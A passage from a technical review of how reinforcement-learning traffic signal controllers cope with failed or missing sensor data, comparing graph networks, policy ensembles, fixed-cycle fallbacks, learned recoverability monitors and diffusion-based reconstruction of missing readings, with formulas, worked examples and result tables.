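Neighbours also help less when they fail together. In *When Missingness Follows the Graph*, Chialà, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) analysed a method that fills gaps by repeatedly averaging neighbouring values, and proved that the estimates inside a connected group of failed sensors depend only on the working sensors right beside it. If a shared cable fails and cuts off ten consecutive detectors on a street, all ten estimates come from the two working detectors on either side of them, whereas eleven working detectors would contribute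 if the ten failures were at alternate positions. In a test on medical data, the average score of three such methods was about 4% lower with clustered gaps than with the same number of scattered gaps.

### Learned attention instead of fixed averages

A graph convolution weights neighbours only by their number of links. CoLight, a signal controller from 2019, instead learns how much weight to give each neighbouring intersection, and the weights change with traffic. Zhang and colleagues, who used CoLight as a baseline for CoordLight, describe it as a graph attention network trained by deep Q-learning.

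Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HALight*, use a simple form of attention. From its current representation, each intersection computes three short lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. Intersection i then weights its neighbour j by how well its own query matches the neighbour's key:

α(i, j) = exp( q(i)·k(j) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(i)·k(j′) / √d )

h′(i) = Σ α(i, j) × v(j)

Both sums are over the neighbours of i, and d is the length of the lists, which is 16 in HALight. If three neighbours have match scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

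In principle, attention could learn to ignore failed sensors. Suppose the three lanes in the earlier example have equal scores, and a missingness flag lowers the third lane's score by 5. Its weight drops to 0.3%, and the weighted average is 6.98, close to the correct 7. Without a flag, a failed detector produces the same key as an empty lane and gets the same weight. Training also needs to include failures, because the network can't learn to use a flag that is always 0.

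Attention doesn't reliably help even when every sensor works. Zhang and colleagues added the same extra traffic data to CoLight and to MPLight, which has no graph, and reported travel times for both. The CoLight version was faster in two of six scenarios. One of those was by far the largest network, 196 intersections in New York, where average travel time was 1,025 seconds with the CoLight version and 1,305 with the MPLight version.

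### The same weights at every intersection

The strongest argument for graph networks is that one trained controller can run on road networks of any size. In Shi and colleagues' design, all nodes of the same type use the same weights. A layer that turns 16 numbers per node into 16 new ones has 256 weights, whether the road network has three signals or 75. Separate controllers would need a new set of weights for each signal.

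With working sensors and normal traffic, the two graph models had delay scores of 288 and 312 on a synthetic network that no controller had trained on. Independent controllers without a graph scored 1,258, which was worse than fixed-time control's 789.

But transfer has limits. *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks* uses one shared neural network to score each permitted movement, then a fixed rule to add up the scores for each intersection's phases. The policies kept their performance on unfamiliar grid layouts but were sensitive to changes in signal coverage. One trained policy ran on all five city networks in the study, with mixed results.

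### Missing speeds and positions in Manhattan and Luxembourg

Shi and colleagues tested sensor failure and transfer to new networks together. They trained their controllers for 60 episodes, with complete data, on randomly generated networks of two to ten intersections. They then used the controllers, without further training, to run simulated signals in part of Manhattan (a regular grid with 75 signals) and part of Luxembourg (an irregular network with 22).

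In these tests, 20%, 40% or 60% of the vehicle data was missing. The failures set only speed and position to zero. The number of vehicles in each lane stayed correct, so the graph kept a node for every vehicle. Even a vehicle whose features are all zero affects its lane's representation, because the network adds a learned constant to the features before the first step. A failed lane detector would have removed that lane's vehicles from the graph.

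The delay score adds up how far each vehicle falls short of its maximum possible speed. Each second, a stationary vehicle adds 1 and a vehicle at half speed adds 0.5. The published scores cover 1,000 seconds and are divided by 100, so a score of 438 equals about 44 vehicles standing still throughout. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| City | Graph model | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing | Rise from 20% to 60% |
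| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan | Lane-level | 484 | 497 | 696 | 44% |
| Manhattan | Vehicle-level | 414 | 518 | 653 | 58% |
| Luxembourg | Lane-level | 490 | 596 | 724 | 48% |
| Luxembourg | Vehicle-level | 438 | 531 | 679 | 55% |

Delay rose faster under the more detailed model as more data went missing, but it was still about 6% lower in both cities when 60% of the data was missing. The more detailed model was therefore still the better choice, at least for this mild kind of failure.

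Which model's delay rises faster also depends on the missing rates compared. In Manhattan, the delay of the simpler, lane-level model rose by 3% between 20% and 40% missing, then by 40% between 40% and 60%. The vehicle-level model's delay rose by about a quarter over each interval.

Fixed-time control had a delay score of 1,356 in Manhattan, about twice that of either graph model at 60% missing data. In Luxembourg it scored 594, which the lane-level model matched at about 40% missing data and the vehicle-level model, by interpolation, at just under 50%. Both models had similar delays in the two cities, so the difference in break-even points comes almost entirely from how well the fixed schedule suited each city.

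Shi and colleagues give no result for these cities with complete data, so the effect of the first 20% of failures is unknown. If the vehicle-level model's delay in Luxembourg would have been 430 with complete data, those failures had almost no effect, but if it would have been 300, they raised delay by 46%.

The tests also include no learned controller without a graph. Shi and colleagues explain that their independent controllers don't scale to networks of this size. Their earlier test on networks of 3 and 30 intersections did expose such a controller to sensor failures, but it included no graph model for comparison. The results show how two graph models deteriorate, and can't show whether the graph slowed the deterioration. Nor did either model train with failures, which had helped Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller so much. (An ensemble built on the vehicle-level model did better than both.)

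### Voltage control with and without a graph

Power grids offer a more direct comparison. Voltage in a local distribution grid tends to fall with distance from the substation, so a controller adjusts voltage regulators, capacitors and batteries to keep it within 5% of its normal value. In *A Graph Policy Network Approach for Volt-Var Control in Power Distribution Systems*, Lee, Sarkar and Wang (2021) trained two kinds of controller with the same learning algorithm, number of layers and layer width. One received all the readings as a list, and the other as a graph whose edges follow the power lines.

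Both trained on complete data. Lee and colleagues then set the voltage readings of randomly chosen nodes to zero and measured how far each controller's reward fell below its own reward with complete data:

| Grid | No graph, 25% missing | No graph, 50% | No graph, 75% | Graph, 25% missing | Graph, 50% | Graph, 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13-bus | 25% | 75% | 154% | 7% | 24% | 45% |
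| 34-bus | 17% | 54% | 167% | 5% | 13% | 47% |
| 123-bus | 38% | 111% | 272% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 8500-node | 14% | 37% | 86% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Rewards here are penalties, so a fall of 272% means the penalty grew to 3.7 times its original size. The graph controller lost much less in every test with missing readings. When the readings contained random errors instead, the controller without a graph lost less in every test than it had with missing readings, while the graph controller lost less in some tests and more in others. The graph controller still did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. It did worse only on the 34-bus grid with errors in a quarter of the readings, where it lost 12% and the other controller lost 6%.

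Lee and colleagues suggest that neighbouring nodes fill in the missing values. This can be only part of the explanation, because their network averages the zeros in with the real readings. If two nodes read 1.00 and 0.98 and a third reads zero, the average is 0.66, far outside the normal range. They also suggest that the controller without a graph learned accidental correlations between distant nodes, which misled it when readings vanished. The graph controller could not combine distant readings as freely.

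The graph controller's robustness does not depend on averaging the representations of all the nodes before choosing its actions, although averaging could dilute any single fault. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that used only the nodes with control equipment. With 75% of voltages missing on the 123-bus grid, it lost 7%, compared with 12% for the averaging version. When they added direct links from each voltage regulator to every node downstream of it, the loss fell to 2% for the version that used only equipment nodes but rose to 26% for the averaging version, which is still only a tenth of the loss without a graph.

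The result for the largest grid is harder to interpret. The graph controller lost 5% whether a quarter or three-quarters of the voltages were missing, which suggests that it hardly used individual voltages. It had also learned more slowly than the other controller on large grids. Lee and colleagues think this is because information could travel only four links in a grid up to 272 links deep.

Voltage may also suit this approach better than traffic does. Neighbouring points on a power line have nearly equal voltages, so one reading is a good estimate of the next. But neighbouring lanes can have queues of 14 and 0 if one serves through traffic and the other a rarely used turn.

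### Graph controllers with dead lane detectors

Recent traffic studies offer little evidence that graph networks have a general advantage. *Sim2Signal* doesn't test this, because neither of its two base controllers uses a graph. Hu and colleagues ran the closest test, in simulations of two road networks in Hangzhou. They set all the vehicle counts for randomly chosen lanes to zero for a whole hour, which is the dangerous failure that Shi and colleagues left out. All the learned controllers were trained with such failures and had a memory of earlier readings.

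The table compares a controller with graph attention to one without a graph, on the larger network of 16 intersections. Each uses one set of weights for all intersections. The values are average travel times in seconds, and a dash means training failed to converge.

| Lanes missing | Moderate traffic, no graph | Moderate traffic, graph | Heavy traffic, no graph | Heavy traffic, graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
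| 0% | 295 | 295 | 304 | 304 |
| 10% | 301 | 303 | 317 | 352 |
| 20% | 306 | 316 | 360 | 365 |
| 30% | 307 | 309 | 384 | – |
| 40% | 312 | 308 | – | – |

Fixed-time control took 308 seconds in moderate traffic and 333 in heavy traffic. In heavy traffic, the graph controller was therefore slower than fixed-time control with readings missing from 10% of lanes, while the controller without a graph became slower somewhere between 10% and 20%.

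Across the two road networks, both controllers converged in 11 settings with missing lanes, and the graph controller had longer average queues in ten of them. This doesn't prove that using a graph makes control worse, because results varied widely between the 100 test scenarios in each setting and the two controllers also process past traffic differently. But a benefit as large as the one in the power grids would probably have shown up in these results.

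Sharing weights across intersections makes transfer possible but may be a disadvantage here. Hu and colleagues compared shared and separate weights on the smaller network under the same learning algorithm, and separate weights generally gave better results when lanes were missing. The intersections had different layouts, and a shared policy has to be a compromise between them.

HALight gives each intersection its own weights and lets neighbours exchange short messages. Hu and colleagues compared it with the same design without messages. In heavy traffic on the larger network, with readings missing from 40% of lanes, messages cut average travel time from 392 to 314 seconds. But another controller without messages, which differed mainly in how it updated its weights during training, averaged 317 seconds. The messages therefore seem to have helped more by making up for an unstable training method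 than by replacing the missing readings.

A test of unreliable communication supports the same conclusion. With 40% of lanes missing, Hu and colleagues replaced up to half of the messages with zeros while HALight was running, and average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the controller made little use of the messages after training.

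Messages may matter more when an intersection has no readings from a whole approach, such as when a camera fails. Hu and colleagues hid all the lanes from one direction at randomly chosen intersections of the smaller network. In heavy traffic, HALight had shorter queues than both the graph-attention controller and the controller that had taken 317 seconds in the earlier test. The other two controllers performed substantially worse as these failures became more common.

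## Combining policies and switching between them

The vehicle-level graph model used for Manhattan and Luxembourg is part of a larger controller called RGLight. Shi and colleagues paired it with a second model that takes the same graph as input but learns differently, and both contribute to every decision. A controller that combines the outputs of several trained policies is called a policy ensemble. Other designs keep a fallback policy, such as a fixed signal cycle, and switch to it when sensor readings become too poor.

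### Learning the spread of future rewards

RGLight's first model estimates the mean total future reward for each action. But the same action in the same state can lead to different totals, depending on which vehicles arrive next. The second model uses *distributional reinforcement learning* to estimate the distribution of those totals as a set of quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that 90% of the totals fall below, and the 0.5 quantile is the median.

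A network can learn a quantile by *quantile regression*, which penalizes errors in the two directions differently. If u is the target minus the estimate, the loss for quantile τ is

L(u) = τ × u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) × |u| if u < 0

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 9 for an estimate that is 10 too low and 1 for an estimate that is 10 too high. The average loss is therefore smallest when 90% of the targets lie below the estimate.

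This loss is less sensitive to outliers than the squared error used to train the first model. Suppose five visits to a state led to totals of −360, −365, −365, −370 and −1,000, the last because of a gridlock. The squared error is smallest at the mean, −492, while the median loss is smallest at the median, −365. Each example changes the network in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the current estimate is −365, the error is 635 for the gridlock and 5 for the total of −370, so the gridlock has 127 times the effect under squared error. Under the median loss, both have the same effect. Shi and colleagues use a version that is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, which still limits the effect of an outlier.

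The second model is an *implicit quantile network*, which can estimate any quantile. It draws a quantile level τ at random between 0 and 1, turns it into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list item by item with the graph network's representation of the intersection. A final layer converts the product into an estimate for each action.

To get a Q-value, however, the model averages its estimates over many values of τ, which brings the outliers back. In the example, five evenly spaced quantiles are the five totals, and their average is again −492. In principle, the two models should end up with similar Q-values if they train for long enough, so any advantage of the second has to come from how it learns in a limited time. Shi and colleagues did find that it converged faster and formed different internal representations.

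### The combination rule

Shi and colleagues train the two models separately and combine them only when the controller runs. Each model's Q-values first go through an exponential normalization:

P(a) = exp( Q(a) / T ) / Σ exp( Q(a′) / T )

The sum is over all the actions a′, so each model's scores add up to 1. T is called the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the scores more even. The controller then takes a weighted average and picks the action with the highest result:

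S(a) = 0.6 × P₁(a) + 0.4 × P₂(a)

P₁ comes from the ordinary model and P₂ from the distributional one. Shi and colleagues chose the weight of 0.6 and a temperature of 5 after preliminary simulations.

Each second, RGLight either keeps the current phase or moves to the next. Suppose the ordinary model's Q-values are 10 for keeping and 8 for moving on, which become scores of 0.60 and 0.40. The distributional model's Q-values are 5 and 9, which become 0.31 and 0.69. The combined scores are about 0.48 for keeping and 0.52 for moving on, so the signal changes. This happens even though the ordinary model has the larger weight, because the distributional model's two values are further apart.

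The normalization limits how much a wide gap between the distributional model's Q-values can affect the choice of action. Even if that model puts its whole score on one action, it can't override the ordinary model's choice once the ordinary model's Q-values differ by more than about 8. With a plain weighted average of Q-values, a wide enough gap in either model could always determine the action. The limit gives some protection if a false reading produces wild Q-values in the distributional model, but none if this happens in the ordinary model, because its Q-values then determine the action.

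### Results with missing data

In the test, described earlier, models trained on complete data ran with vehicle speeds and positions missing. The table gives the ensemble's delay score and its improvement over the vehicle-level graph model alone.

| City | Data missing | Ensemble's delay | Reduction in delay | Reduction in travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan | 20% | 364 | 12% | 1% |
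| Manhattan | 40% | 398 | 23% | 11% |
| Manhattan | 60% | 493 | 25% | 14% |
| Luxembourg | 20% | 419 | 4% | 11% |
| Luxembourg | 40% | 502 | 6% | 10% |
| Luxembourg | 60% | 546 | 20% | 16% |

The ensemble did better in every case. As the share of missing data rose from 20% to 60%, its delay increased by 35% in Manhattan and 30% in Luxembourg, compared with 58% and 55% for the graph model alone.

Part of this improvement probably has nothing to do with missing data. On a synthetic network where every sensor worked, RGLight's delay score was 244 and the graph model's was 288, a 15% reduction. The reduction was also 15% when traffic doubled. With 20% of the data missing, the reductions in the two cities were smaller. The networks differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that RGLight is a better controller in general. Only the larger gains at higher missing rates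 point to extra robustness.

### Do the switching rates explain the gain?

Shi and colleagues explain the ensemble's success partly by how often it changes the lights. On a grid of four intersections with 1,800 vehicles an hour, they measured the share of signals that changed phase in a given second:

| Controller | Signals changing per second | Average time between changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary graph model | 10.9% | 9 seconds |
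| Ensemble | 5.8% | 17 seconds |
| Distributional graph model | 3.1% | 33 seconds |

In a video of the simulation, they observed that the ordinary model's frequent signal changes led to gridlock, while the distributional model kept traffic waiting too long so that less busy lanes could advance. The ensemble fell in between and performed best. If each change took three seconds of yellow, as at Rodrigues and Azevedo's intersection, the ordinary model would lose about a third of its time to yellow lights, the ensemble a sixth and the distributional model a tenth.

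But all the sensors worked in this test, so the rates don't explain why the ensemble coped better with missing data. At the highest traffic demand, the ensemble changed phase more often than either of its members, so it wasn't always a compromise between them. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it creates different traffic conditions. If the ordinary model's main fault is changing phase too soon, a minimum green time might correct it without a second model.

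Their broader tests give better evidence that the two models complement each other. These tests covered 16 combinations of grid size and demand, again with no missing data. The distributional model did better on small, congested networks, and the ordinary one did better on large networks with lighter traffic. The ensemble was the best controller in most of the 16 combinations.

### Two models with the same false readings

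An ensemble improves on its members when their errors differ. If the two models' errors are equally large and uncorrelated, weighting them 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the typical error by 28%. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 2%. RGLight's members learn differently, so some of their errors should be unrelated. But both receive the same false zeros, and if a moving vehicle appears stationary, both are likely to overestimate the queue.

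Combining different sources of data addresses this problem more directly. The composite controller in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* also uses reports from connected vehicles, and these don't depend on the faulty detectors. With 30% of lanes affected, raising the share of missed vehicles from 10% to 50% increased the queue-only rule's average delay from about 194 to 221 seconds but affected the composite controller much less.

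Shi and colleagues suspect that the distributional model's loss makes it less sensitive to outliers. That could help if outliers occurred in training, but RGLight trained on complete data. When readings go missing later, the network computes Q-values from an unfamiliar input without calculating a loss.

There is evidence that distributional learning helps when the noise is present during training. In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) added random errors to the inputs while several algorithms learned two simple control tasks (balancing a pole and driving a weak car up a hill) and two Atari games. The table shows each algorithm's final score as a percentage of its score without noise. The categorical method estimates the probability that the total reward falls in each of a set of ranges.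 Dashes mark combinations without a published figure.

| Task | Size of errors (standard deviation) | Ordinary | Quantile | Categorical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole balancing | 0.05 | 44% | 55% | 67% |
| Pole balancing | 0.1 | 29% | 43% | 47% |
| Hill climbing | 0.0125 | 32% | 79% | – |
| Breakout | 0.01 | 59% | 81% | 147% |
| Breakout | 0.05 | about 0% | 73% | 89% |
| Qbert | 0.05 | 11% | 35% | – |

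The two distributional methods kept more of their performance in every comparison that used random noise. The Atari averages come from only three runs each, so the 147% may be partly due to chance, though Sun and colleagues suggest that mild noise improved exploration. The pattern was less consistent when the errors were chosen to do damage. In one pole-balancing test, the quantile method kept 26% of its score and the ordinary method kept 35%.

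Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Under squared error, the effect of a small change in the input on the loss grows with the size of the prediction error, so it has no upper limit. They prove that the categorical loss has a limit, which depends on the network's weights and the number of ranges but not on the amount of noise. The proof doesn't cover the quantile method that RGLight uses, but the experiments suggest that a distributional model might be more useful in a controller that, unlike RGLight, trains with failing sensors.

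Shi and colleagues left out two comparisons that would show where RGLight's robustness comes from. They tested the distributional model alone on complete data but reported no results for it with missing data, where it may have matched the ensemble. They also didn't test an ensemble of two ordinary models with different random starting weights. If that ensemble did as well as RGLight, the benefit would come from averaging, and the distributional model would be unnecessary. Their 30 runs per setting varied the vehicle trips, so the runs don't show how much the result would change if the models were retrained.

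### Falling back on a fixed cycle

An ensemble uses both of its policies at every step, even if one relies on readings that have just failed. *BlindLight* (Jiang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) instead switches between two policies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it uses an ordinary learned policy when observations are good and a cyclic policy when their quality drops. Their summary doesn't give the threshold for switching or the resulting travel times.

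A cyclic policy is a good fallback because it gives every phase green in turn, so a false zero can't leave a lane on red indefinitely. A fallback that needs sensors is much less useful. In *Sim2Signal*, max-pressure control at a single intersection in the Tempe network had an average travel time of 269 seconds when 20% of sensors failed and 504 seconds when 70% failed. With fixed timings, the average was 198 seconds regardless of the failure rate.

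The same test indicates roughly how much a bad trigger would lengthen trips. Under PressLight, a learned controller that aims to even out upstream and downstream queues, the average trip took 169 seconds with 20% of sensors failing, 236 with 50% and 425 with 70%. Switching to fixed timings at 20% would add 29 seconds to the average trip, while staying with PressLight would add 38 seconds at 50% and 227 at 70%. If PressLight's travel time rises steadily between the measured points, the best point to switch is a failure rate of about 33%.

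The controller may not know the failure rate, because some failed detectors keep sending plausible numbers. If the rate is either 20% or 70%, switching policies is better on average when the probability of the higher rate exceeds 29 / (29 + 227), or 11%. If the alternatives are 20% and 50%, the probability has to exceed 43%. The trigger should therefore be more sensitive to failures that would do more harm. A count of failed sensors doesn't measure harm, because losing the only detector on a busy approach may matter more than losing several on quiet ones.

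Thresholds also don't transfer between sites. In *Sim2Signal*'s Bullhead network, PressLight took 211 seconds with just 5% of sensors failing, while fixed timings took 183. A threshold set for Tempe would keep PressLight running in Bullhead even though fixed timings were faster.

An overly sensitive trigger can leave the learned controller almost unused. In the burst settings described earlier, all sixteen sensors work only about 5% of the time, so if a single dead sensor activates the fallback, the intersection runs on fixed timings about 95% of the time. If the trigger requires six dead sensors, the fallback runs about 4% of the time.

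Switching to the fallback too late lengthens the total wait, because the queue hidden by the sensor failure keeps growing. In the earlier example of two approaches, the sensor on the first approach fails with 12 vehicles waiting, and one more arrives at each ten-second step. Suppose the fallback gives the approaches green alternately, which shortens the first queue by one vehicle every two steps. If the controller switches after one minute, the queue peaks at 18 vehicles and the total wait before it clears is about 420 vehicle-steps. If it switches after five minutes, the queue peaks at 42 vehicles and the total wait is about 2,600 vehicle-steps, six times as much.

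A short confirmation period is still worthwhile, since a single lost message shouldn't activate the fallback. The return to the learned policy also needs a delay, or an intermittent detector will make the controller alternate between the two policies.

Hu and colleagues mention CROSS, a signal controller that uses a *mixture of experts*, a set of specialized sub-policies, to adapt to different traffic scenarios. Such a design could in principle include an expert for failed sensors, but the controller would need to be trained with sensor failures to learn when to use that expert.

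### Triggers that predict the outcome

A trigger can also respond to what is likely to happen next instead of to the quality of the readings. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed one for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. Their fallback is a policy that only regains balance. A neural network predicts how close the robot would come to standing still and upright within three seconds if the fallback took over now. When the predicted outcome gets too poor, the fallback takes control while it can still prevent a fall.

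The fallback also takes over when the prediction itself is unreliable. To detect this, Feng and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the first one's predictions, but include a fixed random component that makes the two networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar states. They treat a difference above a threshold as danger. Differences between RGLight's two members could provide a similar warning, but its rule averages their outputs and discards the difference. Such a warning would work for strange combinations of readings, like queues of 14, 15, 13 and 0 in neighbouring lanes, but would probably miss a false zero that looks like an ordinary empty lane, because both models would have been trained on similar readings.

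Feng and colleagues tested the monitor in 4,096 simulated trials per setting. With a healthy walking policy and no pushes, the robot never fell and the fallback never took over. Under severe noise and sensor blackouts, the robot fell in 35.0% of trials without the monitor and 10.6% with it. But the fallback took over in 93% of trials, so in more than half of all trials it interrupted a robot that would probably have stayed up. Those interruptions may be worthwhile for a robot near people or expensive equipment. At an intersection, where the readings might stay poor for months, the controller would run the fixed cycle nearly all the time.

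False alarms depend heavily on how the monitor learns. A version that ignored the time remaining in the three-second window reacted to more than 86% of harmless states. Under the hardest pushes, even the best version confidently predicted failure an average of only 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. Traffic queues build up over minutes, so a signal controller would have far more time to react.

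A monitor's reliability depends on its own inputs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared sensing failure can undermine both the check on a command and the fallback. Feng and colleagues describe the blackouts as a fault in the walking policy's inputs, and don't specify whether the monitor and the balancing policy lost the same readings. The shared fault can't affect a fixed signal cycle, but it can affect the trigger that activates the cycle. If a dead detector reports an empty lane and the trigger relies on that reading, the cycle never starts.

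*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a fallback controller that provably reaches its goal with a learned policy that improves performance. At each step, a simple mechanism chooses between the two so that the guarantee still holds. A traffic signal has no final goal to reach, so the closest equivalent is keeping queues from growing without limit. A fixed cycle does this only if each approach gets enough green for its traffic. In the two-approach example, alternating green lets 1.5 vehicles per step leave each approach, so if arrivals rose from 1 to 1.6 per step, the queues would grow under the fallback too.

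## Reconstructing missing readings before the controller acts

State reconstruction uses readings from the working sensors, which a fixed cycle would ignore, to estimate what the failed ones would have measured. It then passes the completed state to the original controller. Because the controller doesn't change, a city could add this step to a learned controller or to a hand-written rule such as max-pressure control.

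As with the plasma controller's running averages, the drawback is that the controller makes the same decision from an estimate of 8 vehicles whether the evidence strongly supports 8 or allows anything from 2 to 14. In the bachelor's thesis *Using Deep Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning to Improve Traffic Flow*, van der Vleuten (2021) tried to give the controller this uncertainty as well. A neural network estimated the probability of each possible vehicle count in the lanes of intersections without sensors. CoLight, the graph-attention controller described earlier, then received the most likely count and the *entropy*, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread.

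Average travel time was 1,146 seconds when CoLight had no data from those intersections, 515 seconds when it received the most likely counts, and 490 seconds when it received the entropy as well. Most of the improvement came from the most likely counts. A combination of max-pressure control and fixed timings still did better, at 402 seconds.

### Filling in an intersection from its neighbours

In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated road networks in which some intersections have no sensors. They estimated the missing vehicle counts by averaging the counts from neighbouring intersections one step earlier, since vehicles that leave one intersection soon arrive at the next. If four neighbouring lanes held 4, 9, 2 and 5 vehicles at that step, the estimate is 5. A graph neural network gave less stable results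 than this average.

This average avoids false zeros, but it doesn't respond to the local signal. The estimate stays near 5 while the real queue grows during a five-minute red, and it stays near 5 after a long green has cleared the lane.

Estimated counts are enough to run a controller, but training one also requires rewards. Mei and colleagues' reward is the negative of the total queue at an intersection, which nobody can measure there without sensors. They therefore trained a second network, g, at intersections with sensors to predict the reward from the state and the action. At the other intersections, they applied it to the estimated state ŝ:

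r̂ = g(ŝ, a)

An error in ŝ then does damage twice, because it distorts both the controller's input and the reward that the controller learns from.

The table gives average travel times in seconds when a quarter of the intersections had no sensors (4 of 16 in the first two networks and 12 of 48 in New York). In all rows but the first, the intersections with sensors used learned controllers.

| Control at intersections without sensors | Hangzhou | Synthetic grid | New York |
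| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed timings, here and everywhere else | 609 | 714 | 1,100 |
| Fixed timings | 396 | 574 | 1,013 |
| Max-pressure control with estimated counts | 383 | 720 | 1,219 |
| Separate policies, trained on estimated counts and rewards | 653 | 877 | 1,332 |
| Shared policy, trained only where sensors exist | 332 | 661 | 415 |
| Shared policy, trained on measured and estimated data | 334 | 538 | 508 |
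| The same, with extra training on predicted rewards | 331 | 540 | 317 |

The policies that learned only from estimates did worse than fixed timings in all three networks. A shared policy avoided this, probably because most of its training data came from real sensors. Estimated rewards did not clearly help the shared policy. They cut travel time from 661 to 538 seconds on the synthetic grid and made no difference in Hangzhou. In New York, travel time rose from 415 to 508 seconds, but results varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance.

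Reconstruction also failed in some milder cases. When three of the sixteen intersections in the synthetic grid were unobserved, the shared policy trained only at intersections with sensors took 808 seconds, compared with 714 for fixed timings. When two adjacent intersections lacked sensors, every method got worse except the one that ran fixed timings at the unobserved intersections.

### Using the recent past

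A lane's past readings are often a better guide to its current queue than readings from neighbouring lanes. When a detector fails, a program can start from the last count and, at each step, add the expected arrivals and subtract the expected departures. Suppose one vehicle arrives per step but the program adds 1.1. After 20 steps on red, the estimate is too high by 2 vehicles, and after 200 steps by 20. A green long enough to empty the lane resets the error to zero, provided the program's estimate also falls to zero. Past readings therefore help most in short outages and at junctions where queues clear regularly.

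A *recurrent network* can learn this kind of bookkeeping from data. It keeps a list of numbers, h, which it updates at every step:

h(t) = tanh( W × h(t−1) + U × o(t) + b )

Here o(t) is the current observation, and W, U and b are weights learned in training. The tanh function keeps each result between −1 and 1. If the observation goes missing and o(t) becomes zero, the first term still carries information from earlier steps.

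Noronha and Liang (2025), in *MEMBOT*, tested such a memory on simulated robot arms. They first trained it on expert demonstrations to reproduce the observations and imitate the expert's actions. Then, for each task, they trained a policy that used the memory's output instead of the raw readings. The policy and the memory continue to learn together, which distinguishes this method from a pure repair step.

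At each step, the entire observation was missing with a fixed probability. The table gives success rates for the network in the formula and for a policy without memory.

| Task | Memory | All observations | 80% available | 50% available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slide a plate | Yes | 95% | 45% | 9% |
| Slide a plate | No | 46% | 24% | 1% |
| Press a handle | Yes | 82% | 62% | 7% |
| Press a handle | No | 39% | 20% | 1% |
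| Close a drawer | Yes | 54% | 58% | 62% |
| Close a drawer | No | 64% | 55% | 37% |

Noronha and Liang report in their abstract that MEMBOT keeps up to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations are available. Only the drawer-closing task supports this figure. In the other two tasks, MEMBOT kept about a tenth of its original success rate. Gaps at this availability last only two steps on average, so even very short ones were enough to ruin performance in both tasks.

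The memory also roughly doubled the success rate in those two tasks when nothing was missing, so much of its advantage is unrelated to lost readings. With 80% of observations available, the plate-sliding controller kept 47% of the success rate it had with all observations when it used memory, and 51% when it didn't. But in handle pressing, the controller kept 76% with memory and 52% without it.

In a version with a different recurrent network, training the memory to reproduce observations usually added about one percentage point or less. A memory limited to the last ten observations did as well as one that used the whole history. Both results are weak evidence about traffic detectors, whose outages can last far longer than these 50-step episodes.

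### How a diffusion model fills a gap

Since 2024, much of the work on repairing traffic data has used *diffusion models*, the technique behind many image generators. These models learn to remove noise from data and can then create realistic data from pure noise.

For training, the designers take a complete record of traffic, x(0), and add a random error ε from a bell curve:

x(j) = √a(j) × x(0) + √(1 − a(j)) × ε

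The stage j runs from 1, where a(j) is close to 1 and the record is almost clean, to perhaps 100, where a(j) is close to 0 and almost nothing of the record remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy record x(j), the stage number j, and context such as recent traffic and the last signal phase.

Suppose a queue of ten vehicles has the value 1.0, a(j) is 0.64 and the random error is 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the network predicts an error of 0.4, the estimate of the original value is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.075, or 10.75 vehicles. The procedure then uses this estimate to construct a slightly less noisy version of the data and runs the network again. Each stage starts from cleaner data than the last, so the network can gradually reach values that are consistent with each other.

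To fill a gap, the procedure starts with random noise in place of the missing readings. A mask m marks each reading with 1 if it is known and 0 if it is missing. At every stage, MDRC, the repair system by Li and colleagues, combines the two kinds of reading:

s(j−1) = m × s_known(j−1) + (1 − m) × s_generated(j−1)

At each stage, the known part is the real measurement plus the noise for that stage, and the generated part is the output of the denoising step. If the readings for three lanes are 8, missing and 6, the mask is (1, 0, 1). The procedure replaces the values it generated for the first and third lanes with the measured ones, so only the middle lane keeps a generated value. It adds no noise to the known readings in the last stage.

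The generated value may not fit the known ones at first, because the denoising step produced it before the latest known values were added. MDRC therefore adds a little noise to the combined state and repeats the stage several times before moving on.

A diffusion model produces one plausible value instead of an average. Suppose the available evidence fits a queue of 0 and a queue of 14 equally well. A network trained to minimize squared error would estimate 7, whereas a well-trained diffusion model would generate a value near 0 half the time and near 14 the other half. The generated state looks more like real traffic, so it should be closer to the states the controller saw in training. But if the queue is really 14, half the generated values would be close to the false zero that the repair was meant to remove.

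When readings are noisy instead of missing, MDRC has no trusted values to hold fixed, so it treats the whole observation as partly noisy and denoises all of it. This can also change readings that were nearly right.

### DiffLight and RobustLight

*DiffLight* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses one diffusion model both to fill in missing readings and to control traffic signals. The model fills gaps in the last five observations at an intersection and generates the next three. A second network then chooses the signal phase that would lead from the present observation to the first generated one. To make the model generate futures with short queues, Chen and colleagues set the future rewards in its input to a high value. The system learns from recorded data, so it doesn't need to experiment on real streets.

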